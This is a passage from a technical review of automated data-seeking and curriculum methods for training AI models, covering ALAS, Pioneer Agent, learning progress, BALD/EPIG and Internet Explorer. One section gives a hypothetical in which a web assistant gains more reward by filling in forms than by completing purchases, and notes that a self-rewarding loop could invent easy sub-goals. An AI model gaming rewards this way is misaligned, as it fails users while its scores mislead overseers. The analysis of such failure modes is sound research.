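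These gains are large, but the tests behind them are weak. The Python test had 50 questions and the security test 40. One question in 50 is worth two percentage points, twice the value of δ, so a single lucky answer is enough to justify another round. If the 50 questions were spread evenly over ten topics, a topic would pass the 90% threshold only if the model answered all five of its questions correctly. Atreja writes that the test questions were separate from the training questions, but the paper's pseudocode scores the model on the round's own training data. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the 90% partly measures memorisation. Atreja also compares ALAS with versions that lack web research or further rounds, but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much revising the curriculum contributed.

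The revision rule is also limited because it selects topics by how far they fall short of the threshold, without estimating how much they contribute to the parent goal. A topic at 60% that hardly any user asks about gets more work, while a topic at 92% that matters to every request counts as finished. For the web assistant, the sub-goals would also have to include actions, because a model can answer every question about a shop's returns policy and still fail to find the returns form.

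### Pioneer Agent

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Fastino Labs, that derives sub-goals from failures instead of from a description of the subject. The system can train a small model from scratch or repair one already in use. To repair a model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes through records of the model's answers and groups the failures by likely cause. It sets aside those that training can't fix, such as ambiguous requests. It then writes new inputs to check whether each remaining weakness is systematic, and builds training data for those that are. This data includes corrected versions of the failures and inputs that look similar but have a different correct answer. If the model has been fine-tuned before, the agent adds a sample of the earlier training data to limit forgetting.

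One trial used a model that sorts users' requests into 30 categories and had misclassified 453 of 2,999. The agent found, for example, that the model had put 39 of the 40 misclassified questions about flight status into the category for telling the time, apparently because both kinds of question often begin with "how long". After training on 1,254 targeted examples, the model classified 450 of the 453 correctly and made one mistake on 198 requests that it had previously got right. Atreja and colleagues report this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the accuracy on all 2,999 requests and the second is the accuracy on the 453 earlier failures. The training data also included corrected versions of those failures. The result therefore shows that the agent repaired known mistakes, but is weaker evidence of how the model would handle new requests.

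Diagnosis can also change the sub-goal. In another trial, a model had to mark names of people, places and organisations in news text. It missed 1,890 names but marked 11,367 that weren't there, so the agent focused on reducing false alarms. It added many passages without names, switched to a larger model and accepted only names that the model was almost certain about. The F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, rose from 0.345 to 0.810.

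After each round, the score determines what the agent should change next. Below 80%, the agent rebuilds the data. Between 80% and 95%, it keeps the data and adjusts the training settings. Above 95%, it adds two or three examples for each remaining pattern of failure. If the score falls, it goes back to the previous version. The agent can also give up on a sub-goal. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it attributed 89% of the failures to gaps in the small model's factual knowledge and stopped at a score of 48.6%.

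On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the agent started with a three-billion-parameter model that scored 5.3%, largely because the model wrote new questions instead of choosing an answer. Over 11 rounds, the model's score rose to 72.6%. According to the paper's analysis, the agent identified a mix of data from outside sources as noisy and discarded it, which raised accuracy from 69.6% to 72.6%. However, the appendix attributes the 72.6% to worked reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 and additional validation data. Several things apparently changed at once, so the three-point gain can't be credited to discarding the data alone.

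Failures are good evidence of what users need, but they come only from tasks that users have tried. Users may also stop asking for something that never works, so those failures stop appearing in the records. A curriculum like ALAS's can cover a new pharmacy service before anyone requests it, though it may include topics that nobody needs. The web assistant's builders should probably take most sub-goals from failures and use a written curriculum to look for gaps. Curricula of this kind may eventually direct large-scale web crawling too. Yang and colleagues suggest that future, stronger models could choose which sites to crawl based on gaps in their own abilities.

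### When a sub-goal replaces the objective

A sub-goal's score can rise while its parent goal's score doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new data raises the assistant's score on returns forms from 50% to 80%, but the share of shopping tasks it completes stays at 62%. The right response depends on the cause. Returns may be too rare to affect the total, in which case the sub-goal should get less of the budget. The assistant may fail at an earlier step, such as logging in, which should then become the sub-goal. Or it may have memorised the forms in the test, in which case the builder needs a better test.

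Working on a sub-goal can also make the model worse. After Pioneer Agent repaired all but three of the 453 misclassified requests, it added 17 examples aimed at two of the three. (The third had a wrong label in the benchmark.) Accuracy on the 453 fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, about four more mistakes, and the agent returned to the earlier version. Atreja and colleagues think the new examples interfered with distinctions the model had already learned. A difference this small could also be chance variation between training runs, but going back was sensible either way.

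The problem becomes worse when a system treats a sub-goal as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. Reward functions, which determine an agent's reward in reinforcement learning, often mix the two. The paper gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads an agent to perform badly on people's terminal goals.

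A hypothetical reward for the web assistant shows how rewarding sub-goals can draw a system away from its objective. The assistant earns 1 point for completing the right purchase and 0.1 for each form it fills in correctly, because filling in forms usually helps. A normal purchase takes three forms and earns 1.3 points, but an assistant that fills in 20 forms and buys nothing earns 2. Cutting the reward to 0.01 per form only raises the number of forms needed to beat a normal purchase, because the assistant can keep filling in forms, while a purchase ends the task. Marklund and colleagues show that such environments exist but don't establish how common they are. A data-seeking loop that rewards itself for every sub-goal it completes has a similar weakness, because it can keep inventing easy ones.

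The safest arrangement is to use a sub-goal's score to guide data collection, but only the parent goal's score to decide whether the system keeps the result. ALAS and Pioneer Agent partly do this. ALAS adopts a new version only if accuracy on its test rises by at least one percentage point and no protected topic's score falls by more than a set amount. When Pioneer Agent repairs a model, it accepts at most two new mistakes on a sample of requests that the model previously got right. But these checks apply to a whole new version, so if it was trained on data for ten sub-goals, they don't show which ones helped.

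### Testing a sub-goal with and without its data

To find out what one sub-goal contributes, the builder trains the model with and without its data and compares the parent's score:

value of sub-goal g = S(D + D_g) − S(D)

D_g is the data collected for the sub-goal, D is all the other data, and S is the parent's score on a held-out test after training. The runs with and without D_g should start from the same model and use the same settings. The run without D_g should use the same amount of ordinary data in its place, because otherwise the difference in scores may only reflect more training. Each run also needs repeating, because randomness in training can produce different scores even on identical data.

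The main cost is training. Pioneer Agent trains and tests every change in full because Atreja and colleagues distrust cheaper predictions of the score. They estimate that the ARC-Challenge run took 12 hours and cost $36, or about $3.27 for each of its 11 rounds. Suppose a loop has 20 sub-goals and repeats each training run three times. It needs three runs with all the data and 60 that each leave out the data for one sub-goal. For every round of the outer loop, these 63 runs would cost about $200 at $3.27 each, or about $1,900 at $30 each, a plausible figure for the large models in ALAS.

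Testing sub-goals requires extra evaluation, especially when their effects are small. In the two-skill example, improving checkout raised success by 4.5 percentage points and improving search raised it by 1.5. The builder would need about 800 tasks per model for the expected checkout gain to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, and about 7,000 for the search gain. These figures assume a separate random sample of tasks for each model, and giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. The builder can reduce testing further by testing a whole branch of the tree at once and examining its parts only if the branch takes up much of the budget. The test also requires data that the system has already collected, so deciding what to collect in the first place requires estimates that use fewer resources, such as learning progress.

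The test can also mislead because it measures only the immediate effect. Suppose the assistant can neither find products nor check out in a new kind of shop, so both skills are at zero. Data that raises only one skill to 0.5 doesn't improve the parent goal, since 0.5 × 0 = 0. Data that raises both to 0.5 increases the chance of success to 0.25, but a system that tests the two sub-goals separately would discard both.

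Voyager's library of programs showed little benefit until the agent reached iron tools. Wang and colleagues ran the agent three times with the library and three times without. Wooden tools took an average of 6 rounds of prompting with the library and 7 without, stone tools took 11 and 9, and iron tools took 21 and 29. The only run to reach diamond tools had the library. Three runs are too few to settle the size of the effect, but it makes sense that stored skills matter most once tasks build on one another.

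A builder can reduce this bias by testing a skill together with the skills that depend on it, which are easier to identify if the curriculum lists prerequisites. The system can also keep the data for a sub-goal that adds nothing now and test it again once related skills have improved. But any useless sub-goal could be kept on the grounds that it might help later. The system should therefore record in advance which later skill the data is meant to help and when it will repeat the test, and drop the sub-goal if no gain appears by then. This approach can still discard useful sub-goals when nobody can predict which later skills they will help.

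## Estimating how much a source would teach

Training with and without a sub-goal's data shows what the data contributed once the system has collected it. To choose a source, the system needs a similar quantity in advance:

value of source s = E(D) − E(D + Dₛ)

D is the data the system already has, and Dₛ is the data it would get from the source. E, the target error, is the trained model's error on a development set of tasks like those its users have.

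Measuring how much every candidate source would teach costs too much. With 1,000 sources, three training runs for each and Pioneer Agent's $3.27 per run, one round would cost about $9,800. Sources also affect one another's value, and testing all 499,500 pairs the same way would cost about $4.9 million. The system would also have to fetch data from every source before testing it, and the results would go out of date as the model learned.

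One older technique predicts how much an answer would improve the model before asking for it. The system takes each possible answer to a candidate question, updates the model as if that answer were correct, and averages the resulting errors. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that these updates can require an extremely large amount of computation. Pioneer Agent's classifier had 30 categories, so each candidate request would take 30 updates. A question with a free-text answer has far too many possible answers to try.

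Systems therefore rely on proxies. To compare these proxies, suppose the web assistant's builders take a small sample from each of four sources, train a copy of the model on each sample and test the copies. Error is the share of wrong predictions on fresh examples from the source, and target error is the share of users' tasks that fail. The numbers are invented.

| Source | Content | Error before | Error after | Fall in target error |
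|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adverts that a shop picks at random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | A hotel site the assistant knows well | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | An online card game | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D | Refund forms from unfamiliar shops | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The builders should collect more of D. The last column shows this directly, but filling it in took four training runs and four rounds of testing, which is practical for four sources but not for every page on the web.

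### Prediction error and the noisy TV

The simplest proxy is the model's current average error on a sample from the source. It requires no training, and it correctly ranks B last, because the model has almost nothing left to learn there. But it mistakenly ranks A first. The assistant guesses the next advert wrong 90% of the time, and training can't improve that because the shop chooses adverts at random.

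An agent rewarded for surprise will never stop watching a television that shows random static, because each new picture is as surprising as the last. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. Data that is noise to one learner can therefore teach another. The stock level in a shop looks random to an assistant that cannot see other customers' orders, although the shop's own software could predict it fairly well.

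The error on a source has two parts:

error = reducible error + irreducible error

Only the reducible part has any value. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the irreducible part and subtracting it, or using a measure such as regret, which is the gap between the best possible result and the agent's. Random adverts add nothing to regret because even a perfect assistant couldn't predict them. But the best possible result is usually unknown, especially on a new website.

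### Three conditions for learning

Jiang and colleagues set out three conditions that a task must meet to have high learning potential:

- **Improvability:** the model does not yet fully succeed at the task.
- **Learnability:** the model can learn efficiently to do better.
- **Consistency:** the solution doesn't conflict with the solutions to other tasks.

B barely meets the first condition and A fails the second. A system that spends its budget on tasks like A stalls, because its performance on them could always improve but never does. A proposer rewarded for tasks of medium difficulty relies on the first two conditions.

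The third condition fails if, for example, two simulated shops look identical but the same button places the order in one and empties the basket in the other. Training on the first shop then undoes what the model learned from the second. If the pages show which shop it is, the model can learn a separate rule for each, and there is no conflict. Measuring error or progress on a single source would not reveal this conflict, since each shop is easy to learn alone.

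C meets all three conditions because the assistant plays the card game badly, improves with practice and learns nothing that contradicts its other skills. The conditions identify what a model could learn, but the system still has to decide whether that is worth learning.

### Learning progress

Learning progress avoids the noisy TV by measuring the fall in error:

learning progress = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

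Here t is the number of examples the model has seen from one kind of situation, ē is an average over recent errors, and τ is the number of examples separating the two averages. Oudeyer and colleagues typically set τ to 15 and averaged about 25 errors, so that one lucky prediction would not look like progress. In the invented example, A and B score 0, C scores 0.15 and D scores 0.08.

The errors being compared have to come from the same kind of situation. Some earlier robots compared their latest errors with slightly older ones regardless of what they had been doing, so a robot could earn reward just by switching from a hard activity to an easy one. The web assistant would make the same mistake if it moved from pharmacy forms to the familiar hotel site and counted the fall in error as learning. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot divided situations into regions, each with its own predictor and list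 of errors. It began with a single region containing every situation. Whenever a region held too many examples, the robot split it in two, choosing the split that made the examples in each part as similar as possible.

They tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could emit a tone. Depending on the pitch, a nearby toy moved at random, jumped to the robot or stood still. When the toy stood still, its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot had to predict this distance after each action. It tried everything for about 250 actions, then concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, which were easy to predict. When its errors there levelled off, it moved on to the pitches that kept the toy still. It rarely chose the pitches that made the toy move at random, because its errors there did not fall.

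Oudeyer and colleagues then measured how well the robot could predict the distance to the stationary toy. Over 100 repetitions, its error levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than that of a robot choosing actions at random. But in a typical run, the random robot predicted more accurately for the first 3,000 actions, because a third of its actions happened to involve the stationary toy while the progress-seeking robot was still practising the easy case. A progress-seeking robot isn't told which skill its designers will test, so it starts with whatever it can learn fastest.

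They also put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy to bite and another to hit. It typically progressed from looking around to biting and then to hitting, at first aimlessly and later at the right toy. In 200 runs in a simulation built from the robot's recorded experience, it always reached a period of regular successful biting, and in 78% of runs it also reached one of regular successful hitting, though nobody had programmed either as a goal. These are good results for a robot meant to develop broadly, but the web assistant has a more specific purpose, and choosing sources by learning progress would lead it to the card game.

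The way a builder measures progress also matters. An earlier formula, from Schmidhuber and colleagues, compared the error on one situation before and after the learner experienced it. Oudeyer and colleagues object that, by this measure, a learner that memorises an example at once would appear to make great progress even on random data. Language models can also memorise random text if they train on it often enough, so the builder should measure progress on fresh examples from the source.

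Even then, small samples give unreliable results. With separate samples of 100 examples before and after training, the standard error of D's progress is about 0.07, almost as large as the progress. With 1,000 examples each time, it falls to about 0.02. The system also has to train on some data from a source before it can measure any progress, and a source that requires a skill the model lacks may show no progress until the model acquires that skill.

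### Information about anything and information about the target

Information gain can be estimated before the system knows a candidate's answer. It comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a model assigns probabilities to many possible settings of its parameters, written θ, and revises them as data arrives. Entropy, written H, measures the remaining uncertainty. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain from asking for the answer y to a question x is the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters:

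EIG(x) = H[θ] − average over y of H[θ | x, y]

This equals a quantity that is usually easier to compute:

EIG(x) = H[y | x] − average over θ of H[y | x, θ]

The first term is the model's overall uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the right parameters were known. The difference is large when different parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions, which is why the measure is also called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

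In principle, this solves the noisy TV problem. Suppose a shop shows one of two adverts at random. Every plausible setting gives each advert a 50% chance, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. Now suppose half the settings predict with certainty that the "Continue" button places an order and the other half that it doesn't. The first term is again 1 bit, but the second is 0, so the gain is 1 bit.

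However, the button in the card game may also be worth 1 bit, because BALD measures information about the parameters whether or not it helps with the user's task. Bickford Smith and colleagues show this mathematically with a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to smooth curves. The user cares only about the curve between 0 and 1, but the system measures it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information these measurements give about the whole curve rises without limit, while the information they give about any point between 0 and 1 approaches zero.

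Large collections of data make this worse because they contain more oddities. In a simple experiment with two-dimensional data, BALD chose points to label from a pool of 100,000 and produced a much less accurate classifier than random choice did. It kept choosing points at the edges of the space, which the classifier would almost never encounter. Bickford Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier study of questions about images, in which BALD did no better than random choice until people had removed much of the unsuitable data. This matters for data seeking because the web is far larger and messier than any of these pools.

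Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures the expected fall in uncertainty about the answer y* to a question x* drawn at random from the target tasks:

EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of ( H[y* | x*] − H[y* | x*, x, y] )

In the example of the two buttons, suppose half of users' tasks depend entirely on what "Continue" does and none depend on the card game. Suppose also that the assistant's beliefs about the buttons are independent, and that it considers each possible answer equally likely. Learning about "Continue" removes 1 bit of uncertainty from half the tasks, so its EPIG is 0.5 bits. Learning about the card game removes no uncertainty about the tasks, so its EPIG is 0.

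Bickford Smith and colleagues tested both measures on images of handwritten digits. One task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and any other digit was labelled "neither". With up to 300 labels, EPIG produced much more accurate classifiers than BALD. Its advantage was smaller when the task covered all ten digits. EPIG also did well when the system had no information about the target and used random images from the pool instead. On three other datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD.

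EPIG needs examples of the target questions but not their answers. If the rules on sources permit it, the web assistant's builders could use real requests as target questions without sending them to paid contributors, which would help protect users' privacy. The main obstacle is computation. The system has to compare predictions under many parameter settings, and for classification EPIG usually needs more computation than BALD. The tests above used small models with short lists of possible answers, whereas a language model's answer can be any text. The calculation is easier for some models. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses EPIG with Gaussian processes, for which the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the answer received, so the system doesn't have to average over possible answers.

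BALD and EPIG both rely on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If every plausible parameter setting wrongly predicts that "Continue" places an order, both measures give the question a value of 0. Measuring prediction error would reveal the mistake, so a system should still check a sample of its high-confidence answers for errors.

Another way to bring in the target is to add it to a measure of learning potential. Jiang and colleagues propose a score for each candidate task m:

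score(m) = learning potential + α × distance from tasks already found − Σ βₖ × distance from seed task k

People choose the seed tasks and the weights α and βₖ, and can change them to steer the search. The second term favours variety, and the third keeps the search close to tasks that people care about. Distance is easier to compute than EPIG, and Internet Explorer, a system that gathers images from the web, uses a related reward for similarity to its target data. But similarity can mislead, since a tax form looks nothing like a shop but may still teach the assistant to fill in dates. Bickford Smith and colleagues also point out that filtering out unusual data can remove examples that are rare among the target tasks but informative about them.

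### Gradient alignment

A gradient lists how the error changes as each parameter increases slightly. Training on a source with gradient gₛ moves the parameters by −ηgₛ, where η is a small step size. If the target error has gradient gₜ, then after one step

fall in target error ≈ η × (gₛ · gₜ)

The dot product gₛ · gₜ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when both gradients imply similar changes, zero when the changes are unrelated, and negative when training on the source would harm the target.

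In an invented example, a model has two parameters, the target gradient is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01. D has gradient (1, 1), so its dot product with the target gradient is 2 + 1 = 3 and the expected fall in target error is 0.03. C has gradient (1, −2), so its dot product is 2 − 2 = 0 and the expected fall is zero. Ranking the sources by gradient size, which Jiang and colleagues list among possible measures of information, would put C first, since √5 is larger than √2. Individual random adverts can produce large gradients, but once the model has learned how often each advert appears, the gradients cancel out over many examples.

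Alignment is the only proxy here that directly estimates the change in target error, but only for one small step. After thousands of steps, both gradients may have changed direction. Like the test with and without a sub-goal's data, alignment also works poorly when skills depend on one another. While the assistant fails completely at both search and checkout, the gradient of its chance of completing a purchase is zero, so every source gets the same score. A builder can avoid this by using a target that gives credit for partial success, but this brings back the risk of an assistant that fills in forms without completing a purchase.

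Unlike EPIG, alignment requires correct answers for the target tasks. Copies of those tasks are likely to score very well, because their gradients match the target's almost exactly. The builder should therefore calculate gₜ on the development set and remove any overlap before scoring the sources. Alignment also takes a lot of computation, because a full gradient for a model with 1.7 billion parameters contains 1.7 billion numbers.

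### Price and reliability

The methods so far assume that every source answers, tells the truth and costs the same. Proactive learning drops these assumptions. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, define the utility of asking source o about example x as

utility = P(responds) × P(correct) × V / C

V is the value of the information and C is its cost. The aim is to maximise total expected value within a budget. Sometimes the probabilities are known, as when a laboratory's contract specifies how quickly and accurately it will work. Otherwise the system can spend part of its budget on trial questions and assume that a source will behave similarly on similar examples. Wray and Zilberstein admit that this is a strong assumption.

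Suppose the assistant's builders can get correct answers for the refund forms in D from paid contributors or from another model. A complete and correct batch lowers the target error by 0.05, and the other numbers are also invented:

| Supplier | P(responds) | P(correct) | Cost | Utility per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 0.8 | 0.95 | $40 | 0.00095 |
| Another model | 1.0 | 0.70 | $10 | 0.00350 |

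The other model looks almost four times as good. But the formula gives a wrong answer a value of zero, and training on wrong answers can do harm. If each wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, P(correct) becomes P(correct) − 2 × P(wrong). The contributors' utility then falls to 0.00085 and the other model's to 0.00050, which makes the contributors the better source. The builders need at least a rough estimate of this harm before they buy cheap data.

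Wray and Zilberstein's method handles errors by tracking the probable number of correct labels, since the system can't observe which ones are wrong. It uses this estimate, and whether the last source responded, to decide which source to ask next. In tests with five combinations of sources on each of two datasets, it matched or beat the original proactive learning algorithms. Those tests involved labelling a fixed pool, but a data-seeking system could use the same formula to compare websites, people and simulators.

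Price can also make a poor proxy worse. If the card game, C, is free to play, its utility has no upper limit when V is learning progress, but it is worth nothing at any price when V is the fall in target error. V also changes as data accumulates. A second batch of refund forms usually teaches less than the first, so a system that adds up the original values will buy too much from one source.

### Evidence from language models

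Recent results show that choosing data by a proxy can improve a language model, but they provide little evidence of how accurately the proxy ranks individual sources. Yang and colleagues describe several web-scale examples. In 2024, FineWeb-Edu used a language model's ratings to train a classifier that scores pages by educational value. A model trained on the selected pages did 12% better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 24% better on ARC, a science test, than one trained on unfiltered text. DCLM, a 2024 comparison of ways to build training sets, found that filtering with a model mattered more than any other step.

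Unlike learning progress, a score for educational value doesn't depend on what the model already knows. A page that resembles good teaching material scores highly even after the model has mastered it. Choosing pages by this score suits MMLU and ARC, which test the kind of knowledge found in textbooks. It would probably help the web assistant less, because few refund forms would score highly.

The crawler Craw4LLM is closer to data seeking, because it uses its scores to choose which pages to fetch. It achieved near-ideal performance by crawling about a fifth of the addresses, but that result is an average over an enormous number of pages. At that scale, a proxy can make many small mistakes and still produce a good dataset, whereas a loop that chooses among 20 sources can waste a whole round on one bad estimate.

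The agent studies of 2026 suggest more caution. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, even a proxy based on real benchmark results usually became less useful with repeated optimisation. *AutoTrainess* found a link between improvement and data that resembled the benchmark. This supports measures based on the target, though fitting the test may explain part of the link.

A builder can check how well a proxy works in a particular loop by measuring the real value of a few sources each round. Measuring 20 sources would cost about $200 at Pioneer Agent's prices, the same as testing 20 sub-goals. A useless proxy would put about 95 of the 190 pairs of sources in the right order by chance. The builder should choose at least some of the 20 at random, because testing only the sources that the proxy ranks highly would never reveal good ones that it ranks low. Noise in the training runs will cause some disagreement between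 the proxy and the measured values, so the builder should also check how often two sets of runs agree. If the proxy's agreement with the measured values falls from round to round, the builder should revise the proxy or run more of the short trials that identified D.

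## Choosing where to search next

The proxies in the last section score a source after the system has sampled it. The web holds far more sources than any system can sample, so a data-seeking system also has to predict which untried sources are worth sampling and how much effort to spend on each. *Internet Explorer* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2023) specifies every step of such a search. The system it describes collects images and predates the language-model agents that now choose training data, but its rule for picking the next query is a formula that a builder can check and adapt.

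### How Internet Explorer works

A target dataset, such as a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, defines the final objective. The images have no labels, so the system isn't told that they show pets. It has to find other images that help a model learn features (the lists of numbers that represent a picture) suited to the target. Its possible queries come from the 146,347 noun entries in WordNet, an English lexical database. They include "human face", "marsh clematis", "acidosis" and "chump change", and almost all are useless for any one target.

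Each round has five steps:

1. The system draws 256 concepts from WordNet. In the first round every concept is equally likely, and in later rounds the chances depend on predicted value.
2. GPT-J, a small language model, adds a descriptor to each concept, so that "duck" might become "baby duck". The system sends the phrase to Google Images and downloads up to 100 results.
3. It trains the image model on the new images, mixed with twice as many from the target dataset and earlier rounds.
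4. It scores each new image by its similarity to the target and keeps the better half for later rounds. Each concept gets the average score of its ten best images.
5. It predicts a score for every concept it has not tried and updates the chances of drawing each one.

A full search takes 30 to 40 hours on one graphics card, makes over 10,000 queries and downloads more than a million images. The model trains without labels by learning to match two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, and to tell them apart from other images.

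The reward for a new image y is its mean similarity to the 15 target images nearest to it:

reward(y) = (1/15) × Σ cos(f(y), f(xᵢ))

Here f(y) is the model's list of features for y, and the sum covers the 15 target images xᵢ most similar to y. The cosine similarity cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Li and colleagues expect the model to learn more from similar images, because these are the hardest to tell apart from the target and so lead to larger changes in its parameters.

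### Predicting the value of untried concepts

To generalise from the concepts it has tried, the system uses a Gaussian process. A text model first turns each concept's name, category and definition into a list of 384 numbers, so that concepts with similar meanings get similar lists. From the scores so far, the Gaussian process predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each untried concept. The standard deviation is large when the system has tried nothing similar. The concept's score is

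score = μ + σ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "golden retriever" has scored well. "Labrador retriever" has a similar meaning, so its predicted mean is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The system has tried nothing like "tabby", which has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Adding the mean and standard deviation gives a score of 0.75 for "Labrador retriever" and 0.80 for "tabby", so the system is slightly more likely to search for tabbies.

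Li and colleagues then make each concept's chance of being picked proportional to exp(score / T). They set the temperature T so that the best concept is about 20 times as likely to be picked as the worst. With so many concepts, however, the top 250 would still get at most 3% of the queries. The system therefore gives a fixed 80% of the queries to the top 250 concepts, 10% to the next 750, and the last 10% to the remaining 145,347, which keeps the search from settling on whatever it found first. In a round of 256 queries, that is about 205 for the top group and 26 for each of the other two.

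On the pets dataset, the predictions for cats, dogs and everything else were about equal at first. The first dog query, in iteration 2, quickly raised the predictions for the vocabulary's 246 dog concepts and, to a lesser extent, for wolves and other wild relatives. The first cat query, in iteration 4, did the same for 82 cat concepts. Together with their wild relatives, cats and dogs make up only 0.3% of the vocabulary.

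### How much generalising saves

Li and colleagues calculate the saving for an idealised search. Suppose that, among n concepts, the relevant ones form c clusters of s concepts each. If r relevant concepts remain undiscovered, a system that draws at random needs n / r draws on average to find another. Adding these waits together, from r = cs down to r = 1, gives

draws without generalising = n × H(cs)

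where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. If finding one relevant concept reveals its whole cluster, the system has to find only c clusters, and each is s times as easy to hit as a single concept:

draws with generalising = (n / s) × H(c)

For WordNet's 146,347 concepts, with five clusters of 100, H(500) is about 6.79 and H(5) about 2.28. The system would need about 994,000 draws without generalising and about 3,340 with it, so generalising would make it about 297 times faster. The paper's approximation for the speed-up, s log s, gives 460, which is too high for five clusters.

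The calculation assumes that one query is enough to determine whether a concept is relevant, that the clusters are equal in size and don't overlap, and that one hit correctly identifies every member of a cluster. It also allows the random search to draw the same concept repeatedly. A random search without repeats would finish within 146,347 draws, which reduces the speed-up to about 44 times.

For cats and dogs, Li and colleagues assume two clusters of about 150 concepts, which gives an estimate of 1,500 draws. Their accounts of the real search differ. In the main text, the first cat query comes in iteration 4, after roughly 1,000 queries. According to the appendix, finding both animals took nine iterations, or about 2,300 queries. The estimate is the right order of magnitude either way.

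The saving depends mostly on s, the number of sources whose value the system can estimate from one observation. Many online shops run on the same software, so a web assistant that finds one shop's refund form useful could predict the value of the other shops' forms. It would learn much less from one visit if every shop had built its own site.

### Results and comparison with random search

Li and colleagues tested the features by freezing the image model and training a simple classifier on its output, this time with labels. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images.

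| Target dataset | Before search | Random search | Learned search | Learned search with descriptors | With descriptors and class names | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 39.9 | 39.6 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 62.8 | 57.1 |
| Flowers | 94.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 96.0 |
| Food | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| Pets | 85.3 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
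| VOC2007 (everyday objects) | 58.0 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-100 (general) | 84.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

On Birdsnap, the full method raised accuracy from 39.9% to 54.4% without class names, while random search left it at 39.6%. Random search used no descriptors, so it is fairer to compare it with learned search without descriptors, which reached 43.4%. Choosing better concepts therefore added about four points over random search, and descriptors added another 11.

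Descriptors probably matter so much because repeating a query returns mostly the same images. If the same 250 concepts stayed the highest-ranked, each would be searched about 32 times in 10,000 queries, and without descriptors nearly all of those repeats would be wasted.

Repetition may also explain why random search beat learned search without descriptors on VOC2007, by 70.2% to 68.5%. Random search seldom repeats a concept, and many kinds of pictures are relevant to a dataset of everyday objects. The starting model for VOC2007 also had more to gain from almost any photographs, because it lacked the general training that most of the other starting models had received on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

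Random search also did as well as the full method on a seventh dataset, of satellite images. Both started at 52.5%, and random search reached 54.3% while the full method reached 54.1%. Both added handwritten phrases such as "a satellite photo of" to their queries. Since WordNet is poorly suited to satellite imagery, these phrases may have mattered more than the concepts drawn from it.

CLIP is a strong baseline because its training data probably includes the results of most searches Internet Explorer could make. Without class names, Internet Explorer beat CLIP on pets (89.6% to 88.4%), flowers and satellite images, and lost on the other four datasets. It used 2.2 million images and about 124 GPU hours, compared with 4,000 GPU hours for CLIP.

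Class names helped most on Birdsnap. The system used half its queries to search for the names and drew the rest from the 10% of WordNet closest to them in meaning. It reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 47.1% when it searched for the names alone. A list of sub-goals could narrow a data-seeking system's search in the same way.

A search for images like the target may also download images from the test set. Li and colleagues compared image fingerprints and found that the search without class names had added 27 Birdsnap test images, about 1.5% of the test set, and fewer from the four other datasets they checked. So few images, used without labels, cannot account for a gain of 14.5 points.

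The results also depended on how well the search engine responded to the queries. On flowers, the full method reached 98.4% with Google and 98.1% with the photo site Flickr. With a basic engine that Li and colleagues built from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images, the method stayed at its starting score of 94.6%, slightly below random search at 94.8%.

### Why the reward uses 15 neighbours

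Li and colleagues tried two other rewards on the food dataset, with class names supplied. Their original reward, which uses the 15 nearest neighbours, gave 84.6% accuracy. Using only the nearest neighbour gave 83.2%, and using the image model's own training error gave 81.2%.

If the reward depends on a single nearest neighbour, one odd target image can misdirect the search. The food dataset contains a few outliers, and the system gave high rewards to pictures of zebras because they resembled one of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a zebra picture has a similarity of 0.9 to one outlier and 0.2 to the next 14 closest images, while a picture of curry has a similarity of 0.7 to its 15 closest images. With one neighbour, the zebra picture gets the higher reward, 0.9 compared with 0.7. With 15, its reward falls to (0.9 + 14 × 0.2) / 15, or about 0.25, while the curry picture's stays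 at 0.7.

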